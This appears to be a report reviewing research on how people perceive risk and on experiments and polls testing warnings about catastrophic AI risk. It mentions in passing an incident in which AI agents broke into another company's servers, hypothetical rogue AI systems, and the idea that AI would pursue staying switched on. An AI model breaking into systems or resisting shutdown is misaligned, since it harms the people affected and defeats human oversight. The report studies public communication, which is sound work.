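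### Probability neglect

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked some people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. They asked others about an experiment with some chance of losing $20. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10. People would therefore pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid losing the money when the chance was 1%, but only roughly half as much when it was 99%.

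When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and hardly consider how likely it is. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) calls this probability neglect. He cites studies in which volunteers waiting for a real electric shock reacted more strongly, as measured physically, when the shock was more intense but not when it was more probable. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) concluded more generally in *Risk as Feelings* that emotional reactions to a risk often differ from people's reasoned assessment of it.

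Sunstein tested whether vivid descriptions of harm make people less sensitive to its probability by asking 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173% when the question simply mentioned cancer, and by 81% when it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful. The difference was not statistically significant. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a stronger result from Harvard, where the same increase in risk raised the average from $59 to $241 with the plain description, but only from $211 to $250 with the gruesome one. However, most of the groups had fewer than twenty students, and the chapter gives one of the Chicago medians as $200 where Sunstein had reported $100.

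The theory has done less well in a larger test. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. When they had a 1% chance of receiving their choice, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when they were certain to receive it. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, which failed. Among 7,218 people, 47% chose the kiss when the chance was 1% and 51% when it was certain. This test used a pleasant prize, so it does not refute the finding about shocks. Makani et al. (2024) cite several later experiments on emotional outcomes, including one in which Swiss students considered unpleasant side effects of medicines, and report that such outcomes lead to less adaptive decisions.

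Better evidence shows that people are insensitive to differences among low probabilities even without strong emotion. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that the average person would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one figure, and it is hard to judge a tiny number with nothing to compare it to. But comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. In another study, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

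People also treat some risks as zero. When researchers put the chance of dying on a car trip at 0.00000025, 90% of participants said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, that chance adds up to about 1%. When Slovic and colleagues showed people the lifetime figure, around four in ten said they would use a belt. Once people do take a risk seriously, they will pay much more to eliminate it than to reduce it. Cutting a risk from 1% to zero attracts far more support than cutting it from 4% to 3%, although both save the same number of lives.

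Blame can affect how people react to a risk as much as probability does. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into basements, with radiation from nuclear waste. When the risk was identical, people felt much more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. The source of the radiation affected their reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

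Slovic argues that laypeople have reasonable concerns that death counts leave out, such as whether someone imposed the risk on them. Sunstein accepts this in part, but doubts that it explains most of the disagreement between laypeople and experts. Sunstein has the better case on arsenic, where regulators can estimate the risk. With AI, experts' estimates differ so widely that a listener loses little information by reacting the same way to 5% and 10%. But ignoring the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion would be a serious mistake, because the world's resources are almost certainly better spent on other things than a one-in-a-billion risk.

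### Vivid examples

People judge how common an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. It changes how likely people think an event is, whereas probability neglect makes them disregard the likelihood. Sunstein concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. In one experiment, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, including terrorism. They may have overestimated the chance of terrorism, or pictured an attack and stopped thinking about how likely it was.

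Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that availability, the ease of recalling examples, explains some of the changes in risk judgments since 1978. Their volunteers thought private flying and handguns much more likely to kill many people at once than the 1978 group had. The volunteers answered in August 2013, a few weeks after an airliner crashed at San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. The explanation is plausible, but two surveys of different kinds of people 35 years apart can't show that the news caused the change.

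People who judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples will underrate an unprecedented catastrophe, because there are none to recall. Smaller events can partly make up for this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Those searches show interest in regulation, but not necessarily in regulation to prevent catastrophe.

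Slovic argued that an accident's effect depends on what people think it reveals about the technology. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it did the industry enormous damage because people took it as a sign that nobody fully understood reactors. A train crash that kills dozens changes little, because everyone thinks they understand trains. The Hugging Face incident also killed no one, and its effect likewise depends on what people think it reveals.

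Reassuring people about a risk may not help much. Sunstein cites experiments in which discussing an unlikely danger raised people's concern, even when the discussion was mostly trustworthy assurances that the danger was negligible. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting estimates from industry and government, and they gave more weight to the higher estimate whichever side it came from. If the same holds for AI, a debate between an alarmed expert and a calm one will leave the audience more worried than the average of the two experts.

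### More victims, no more compassion

In 1997 Slovic and colleagues asked students to evaluate a program that would save 4,500 lives by supplying clean water to a refugee camp. The students thought saving the same 4,500 lives was more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In 2014 Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported that compassion may begin to fade with the second victim. Volunteers felt more for a single child in need than for two, and were more willing to donate.

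The best-known result of this kind has not held up. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift to $1.43. A later replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, with about 1,000 people, found no advantage for the girl's story over the statistics. The claim that large numbers put people off is therefore less well supported than the claim that they make little difference.

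Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, explain the insensitivity by distinguishing valuing things by calculation from valuing them by feeling. Someone who calculates adds value for each additional unit, while someone who goes by feeling responds to the kind of thing at stake and barely to the quantity. A person cannot feel eight thousand times more horror at eight billion deaths than at a million.

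### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) ran several studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to test whether laypeople agree.

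Most participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but when the researchers asked Parfit's question plainly, fewer than a quarter agreed with him. Nearly half did when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilized people without killing anyone. About half agreed when the researchers reminded them that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from the larger one. When participants were also told that survivors would build a far better world than today's, about three quarters agreed. The researchers concluded that people asked about a war focus on the immediate death and suffering and overlook the lost future.

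The last version nearly gives participants the answer by telling them that the future is worth having. Even so, the large shifts suggest that most people have no settled view that extinction is only 1% worse. In an expert's warning, "extinction" probably won't sound categorically worse than "billions of deaths" unless the warning explains what else would be lost.

### Fear with a remedy

Public health campaigns have long tried to frighten people, with pictures of diseased lungs, for instance. According to Kim Witte's model of fear appeals, a frightened person asks whether the danger is serious and whether anything can be done about it. If they see an effective remedy, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

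Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages that also told people what they could do and 0.21 for messages that did not. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired overall. That contradicts the strong form of Witte's model, though Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) had found support for that version in a much smaller set of experiments, where threats changed behavior only when people believed they could respond effectively.

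Most of this research concerns health risks that listeners can reduce themselves. A smoker can quit and will personally benefit, but someone frightened by AI has no comparable remedy. The effect of 0.43 is therefore probably an upper limit for warnings about AI.

### Do people shut out warnings of death?

Campaigners who prefer to talk about jobs or children often say that people can't bear to hear about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues base this claim on terror management theory and argue that most of the public is likely to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

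Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed terror management theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. It holds that people manage their fear of death by clinging to a culture that will outlast them, so a reminder of death should make them defend that culture more strongly. In a typical experiment, American students write about their own death or about a neutral subject such as watching television. After a short delay, they read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticizes it. Those who wrote about death favor the patriotic author more strongly than the other students do. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a substantial average effect, with a correlation of 0.35.

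Many Labs 4, a project led by Richard Klein, tried to repeat one of these experiments from 1994. Some laboratories used a protocol that the original researchers had helped design, and others devised their own. In the published analysis of 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, the effect did not appear with either approach. Klein and colleagues concluded that the original result was a false positive, or that the conditions that produced it are not understood or no longer exist.

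Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected to an earlier version of the analysis because the project had not followed its plan to have at least 40 participants in each condition. When they kept only the laboratories that did and used the expert protocol, the effect returned. Their complaint about the plan was fair, but choosing a subset after the results are known makes it easier to find an effect by chance. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalyzed the data under many different inclusion rules. Most of their analyses favored no effect, and the estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations, far below those reported in the older literature.

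Terror management theory mainly predicts that people reminded of death will favor things like a patriotic essay. Even if that is right, it has little to do with whether they ignore warnings. The theory also says that people push conscious thoughts of death out of mind, which is closer to the campaigners' claim, but Many Labs 4 did not test that part. The research on fear appeals is more relevant. It includes many messages about fatal diseases, and such messages usually work a little. Someone who dismisses a warning of extinction may find it implausible or see nothing to do about it.

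### Predictions for a warning about a technology

A survey experiment could compare several versions of the same warning about AI. If people are as insensitive to low probabilities as Kunreuther's volunteers, raising the stated chance of catastrophe from 1% to 10% should increase concern only slightly, as long as each reader sees only one figure. Stating the risk over a lifetime instead of a year should increase concern more, particularly when the annual figure is so small that people round it to zero. Replacing "millions of deaths" with "human extinction" should add little, unless the message also describes the future that extinction would prevent.

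Research on dread and outrage predicts that a warning will have more effect if it names a company and describes something its systems have already done than if it describes an abstract future machine. The seat belt and insurance studies suggest that a proposal to remove the danger altogether, such as a ban on superintelligence, could be more popular than a rule that only lowers it. The comparison with cars suggests the opposite, because people who find a technology useful tend to think it safer and may not want to lose it.

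Terror management, as the campaigners read it, and the fear appeal research lead to opposite predictions about mentioning death. If the campaigners are right, people who read "AI could kill everyone" should become less receptive than people who read the same message without the threat. The fear appeal research suggests they should become somewhat more receptive, and more so if the message includes a believable remedy. Researchers testing this would have to measure willingness to act as well as worry, because people can be frightened by a risk without asking for anything to change, like the volunteers who rated handguns.

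## What experiments on warnings about AI have found

People who warn the public about AI disagree about which danger to mention. Some say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others talk about lost jobs or chatbots that harm children, because they consider extinction far-fetched or think the subject puts listeners off. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested such messages on more than 14,000 people. Most asked participants what they believed a few minutes after reading. Far fewer asked whether the message had made participants want a law, and hardly any checked whether participants acted on it.

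### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake images. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* lists the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among the people who make it. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

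Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three preregistered experiments, filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, 10,800 people in all. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or they read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

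In February participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have, and in June they rated all three. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capacity for existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The rating of its capacity for immediate harm also rose slightly both times.

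The only real support for the hypothesis comes from the May experiment. People who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than people who had seen none. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction makes sense because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. In June the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so a drop of 0.42 is well outside the range. The June experiment also deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one from each category.

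Participants thought existential harm much less likely than immediate harm, but rated the two about equal in impact if they happened. This fits evidence that people's feelings barely grow with the number of victims, although a scale that stops at ten also leaves little room for extinction to score higher than bias.

In the University of Zurich's statement *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or". This is a fair description of readers, since someone who rates each risk separately can raise both ratings. But critics such as the *Nature* editors worry mainly about scarce resources like research money, front pages and legislative committees' time, and a committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose. In February and May, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice,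 but they dropped the rankings in June and the article doesn't discuss them. Their experiments make it unlikely that extinction warnings cause the public to dismiss present harms, but do not show whether the warnings change what institutions spend their time on.

### Ranking messages

Trippenbach and colleagues also think extinction is the wrong subject, but their reason is that it fails to mobilize people. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, this held across all demographic groups, but in the results section existential risk ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

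The experiment used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. In the simplest form of scoring, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as most compelling minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling, divided by how often it appeared.

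In this made-up example, 100 people each see the same four messages once. The last two columns give the results of two possible experiments in which researchers compare support for an AI law between people who read a message and people who read nothing.

| Message | People choosing it as most compelling | People choosing it as least compelling | Score | Rise in support, if messages work | Rise in support, if none works |
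|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 5 | +0.45 | 8 points | 0 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +0.20 | 9 points | 0 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 | 7 points | 0 |
| Extinction | 5 | 60 | −0.55 | 12 points | 0 |

The scores are the same whether every message changes minds or none does. The extinction message could be the most persuasive of the four and still come last, for instance if people choose the message about jobs because they already agree with it. The scores always add up to zero, so some message has to do badly even when all of them are good.

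Trippenbach and colleagues sensibly used a forced choice to bring out differences between messages, since people who rate messages one at a time tend to give nearly all of them high marks. The method is good for deciding which of 18 drafts to print on a leaflet. But it can't support their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, because they had no control group that read nothing and didn't measure participants' views before and after reading.

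Each theme had three messages, so one badly written line can also lower a theme's score substantially. Mental health scored poorly largely because of "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, its average was about zero. The paper gives no similar breakdown for extinction, so it is unclear whether a better sentence could have raised its score.

The researchers are not skeptical that AI could cause extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they hope that pressure over jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. This might not work, since a law that requires companies to report layoffs caused by AI, for example, does nothing to prevent a loss of control. Their focus groups give another reason for doubt, because people who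 cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

There is some evidence that messages about AI and jobs change minds. The polling firm Blue Rose Research combined experiments on over 1,000 short political videos made between January 2025 and March 2026. According to its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), videos that took a populist line on AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on any other topic. But support for a party is different from support for an AI law. The example the firm prints also promises a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing one's home, any of which might win votes without the part about AI.

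That example opens with the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the figure "has no credible empirical basis". Message tests measure only how persuasive a claim is, so a campaign that simply follows the results can end up repeating an indefensible number.

### An incident instead of a warning

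In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus group dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script so that researchers can see which sentences persuade them. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

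Details of the Hugging Face attack had come out by the August sessions, and Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them, including conservatives.

Engagious doesn't say why the executives failed with conservatives. Conservatives may have seen the warnings as advertisements, a familiar suspicion that Serazio (2026) repeats in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. An account of agents breaking into another company's servers is harder to read as a sales pitch, and listeners can believe it without trusting anyone's forecast.

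This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, but focus groups usually have about ten people each, so the July and August rounds may have included only a few dozen people apiece. The script also changed in other ways, which may explain some of the improvement. The August version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had gone over badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious doesn't name its client, but the research was clearly meant to find a winning argument. The firm tested a "pro-safety" script against a "techno-optimistic" one, which it calls the opposition script, and its main finding is that a compelling narrative for safety guardrails exists.

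Trippenbach and colleagues fear that films like *The Terminator* make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. Engagious' participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* after hearing about Hugging Face. The firm suspects that the script encouraged these comparisons by acknowledging the resemblance to science fiction and Hollywood, which gave participants a familiar reference point.

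In July, participants supported all six of the policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Toscano and Stone (2026) describe something similar in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a January report for the Institute for Family Studies. Of the voters they surveyed, 69% said an AI company should face major penalties if its system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% said it should if its system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support for penalties was about as high for a catastrophe described as a specific event with a company to blame as for one of the most upsetting present harms.

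### How far beliefs move

In several studies, researchers have asked people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, shown them something alarming, and asked again. Alexia Georgiadis did this in early 2023 with 500 American and Dutch adults, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. Each read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and it rose more after videos than after articles.

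The study had no control group, and people who have just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity can guess which answer the researcher expects. Georgiadis counted participants as more aware if AI rose in their list of possible causes of extinction. It rose for 40% of them on average, but this method counts only rises, and some will always occur by chance when people answer the same question twice.

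The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a public event in March 2026 about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, partly with objections gathered beforehand, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

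The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%", so the median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answers, 29 went up and 6 went down, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone could give a high answer and still think that regulation could prevent the worst.

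The level of concern in that room is weak evidence of how worried the public is, because of self-selection: people who give up an evening to hear about a book with that title are likely to be worried already. The median in Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, which did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies, was 5%. Among attendees who answered surveys both before and after the event, 93% agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterward 96% agreed, a difference of two or three people, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. These respondents were only half of the roughly 180 people present. If the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second survey, the measured rise is too large.

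Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to mean much. Field (2025) found a related pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that communication should start by explaining such concepts. That may help, but the survey can't show it, because people who already worry about AI are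 the most likely to read about it.

### Arguments with and without replies

Warnings were much less effective in a 2024 study by AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace and Nathan Young gave Americans one written argument each that AI might threaten humanity, and asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment before and after. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four rounds with about 570 people in total. In the first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In the main round, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

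People in the first round ended up less worried than they were before reading anything. Sunstein's evidence had suggested that discussing a danger makes people more anxious, even when most of the discussion is reassuring. The first round was small, and Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so the comparison with later rounds is rough. At Harvard, though, people also heard objections and still became more worried on average. The most likely reason for the difference is that Soares could answer the objections, while the written counterarguments went unanswered. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested printing a response under each counterargument, which would test this explanation directly.

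Grace and Young also included a control argument. They introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising estimates. This casts doubt on any ranking based on which message people find compelling, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues. However, only about 45 people saw each argument in the main round, so some of the ordering is due to chance.

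The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. Campaigners rely on it constantly, and the 2023 extinction statement consists of little else. Another reader pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction. The median participant had started at 11%, so the experts' figure may have been reassuring. Engagious' conservatives were also unmoved by authority, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that for jobs and children, describing the risk worked better than appealing to consensus. None of these studies is strong, but their results agree.

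### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger ran a better-controlled experiment on tone for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk, or none. One article described only the dangers, a hopeful one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger reports that the frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one, even though readers found the frightening article less credible than the others. Nine percent of the frightening article's readers rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of people who read nothing, and they were a third as likely as that control group to rate it "extremely low". The frightening article also increased support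 for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were small enough to be chance. An automatic summary posted under Roniger's article on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless states that hope creates greater support for regulation. The hopeful article may have had an advantage because its readers thought regulation would be more effective, as research on fear appeals would predict. Both the frightening and the hopeful article slightly increased the number of people who intended to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months.

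The frightening article had an effect and didn't backfire, although campaigners who cite terror management theory expect people to shut out warnings of death. Roniger acknowledges that she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and isn't sure she chose the right statistics. There was only one article for each tone, so something else, such as a better example, could also explain the differences. Roniger advises communicators to think about what they want a message to achieve, since the article that worries people most isn't necessarily the one that wins support for a law.

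### From feeling close to doing something

Trippenbach and colleagues also attribute the weakness of extinction messages to remoteness, since people engage more easily with information that touches their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce that remoteness by helping people write a story about their own lives after an event that hasn't happened. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. Language models use the answers to write an opening and work out how the event would affect each person, then suggest the next few words whenever the participant pauses.

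Two experiments tested the effect of writing a story about a problem, but the problems were science funding and satellite security, not AI risk. In the first, 1,007 Americans either used a system to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants, read a story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated. In the second, 894 people did the same with a cyberattack on satellites. Writing their own story made the problem feel closer than reading one did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Writing also raised support for measures to protect satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading. For science funding, the rise in policy support was only 0.16, and the gain over unrelated writing could have been chance.

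People who knew little about a subject changed their views more, and few Americans have settled views on satellite security. Between the experiments, the researchers also replaced a two-question measure of policy views with seven sliders, because answers to the first measure had barely changed. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the questions. A rogue AI system probably resembles the satellite attack more than the funding cuts, since most people have never had to take a side on it. It is still uncertain whether a personal story about a rogue AI system would raise support for regulation.

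A warning can also change people's beliefs without changing their behavior. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 people in which some parents learned that unrestricted AI tools can erode children's skill with numbers. Their view of AI's long-run effect on those skills went from positive to negative, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations. They wanted the tools for their own children just as much as before, but became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone. A child whose parents give up AI on their own may fall behind classmates who keep using it, while a general rule avoids that problem. This suggests that personal habits are a poor measure of whether a warning about AI worked, and that support for a law is a better one.

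Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects, and measured both their attitudes and their actions, including signing real petitions and giving to charity. The chatbots had sizable effects on actions, but those effects did not track their effects on attitudes. If this holds for warnings about AI, the message that raises the most concern in a survey may not bring in the most signatures or donations.

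### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in what they compared. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read headlines about extinction were more concerned about it than people who read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues asked participants to choose between extinction and other subjects, and participants chose the other subjects. The same person could respond in both ways. Roniger's results fit with Hoes and Gilardi's, since each of her three articles did better than no article.

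Differences in method explain much of the remaining variation in results. Kestin and Soares's participants initially put the risk at 50%, while Georgiadis's put it at 13.5%. Grace and Young got lower estimates when people chose from buttons, which included "less than 1%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Comparing levels of belief across these studies therefore makes little sense, and comparing changes is only somewhat safer.

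The table lists the messages that changed each outcome. It leaves out the rankings by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did not measure change.

| Outcome | Messages that raised it | Messages with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | Extinction headlines (Hoes and Gilardi); one article or video (Existential Risk Observatory); a frightening article more than a hopeful one (Roniger); the Hugging Face account (Engagious) | Short written arguments, which lowered it when counterarguments followed (AI Impacts); company leaders' warnings, among conservatives (Engagious) |
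| Priority given to the risk | A talk with questions, for an audience that mostly agreed already (Kestin and Soares) | None tested against other national problems with a control group |
| Support for a policy | Frightening, hopeful and mixed articles (Roniger); evidence of harm to children's skills (*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*); a personal story about satellites (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | A personal story about science funding (Ashkinaze and colleagues) |
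| Willingness to act | Frightening and hopeful articles, slightly, for stated intentions (Roniger) | Evidence of harm to children's skills, for parents' own demand for AI tools (*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*) |

No published experiment has compared warnings about extinction, jobs and children with one another and with no message, using support for the same law as the outcome. Such a test would settle the main dispute among campaigners. Almost no experiments have measured whether people act on a warning. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition in their February experiment, but they don't discuss in their article how many people signed it. None of these experiments varied the stated probability, so they provide no evidence on whether a 10% risk of catastrophe alarms people more than a 1% risk.

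The most serious gap in this research is that none of the researchers who tested warnings about AI questioned the same people again weeks later. Georgiadis did not measure how long effects last, and cites earlier research on other subjects in which about half of an effect tends to persist. Checking this for AI would take a large sample. If a warning raised support for a law by six percentage points and half of that faded within a month, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to answer the second survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining three points. That is roughly fifteen times as many people as Roniger had in each of her groups.

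## What voters say and how they vote

Pollsters have asked national samples questions like those in the message experiments. In November 2026 Americans also voted for a new Congress and, in ten states, on local measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI systems run on. The polls suggest that the public is frightened, but the election results give little sign that fear of a catastrophe decided many votes.

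### How the wording sets the number

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the following month, only 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in a few weeks, and the two polls measured different things. Quinnipiac counted everyone who was "very" or "somewhat" concerned, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a house fire while thinking it very unlikely. It also asked what AI "could potentially" do, which is easy to agree with. ABC's figure includes only people who called the risk high.

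A Politico poll from mid-September shows the same effect within one question. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A headline could accurately use 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers it counts. TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the same poll, gives 70% as the share of Kamala Harris's voters who called the risk moderate, but that is apparently the total for all three answers.

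Three other polls that autumn covered related worries. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In October, Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk.

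| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 US adults, online | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Blaze Media |
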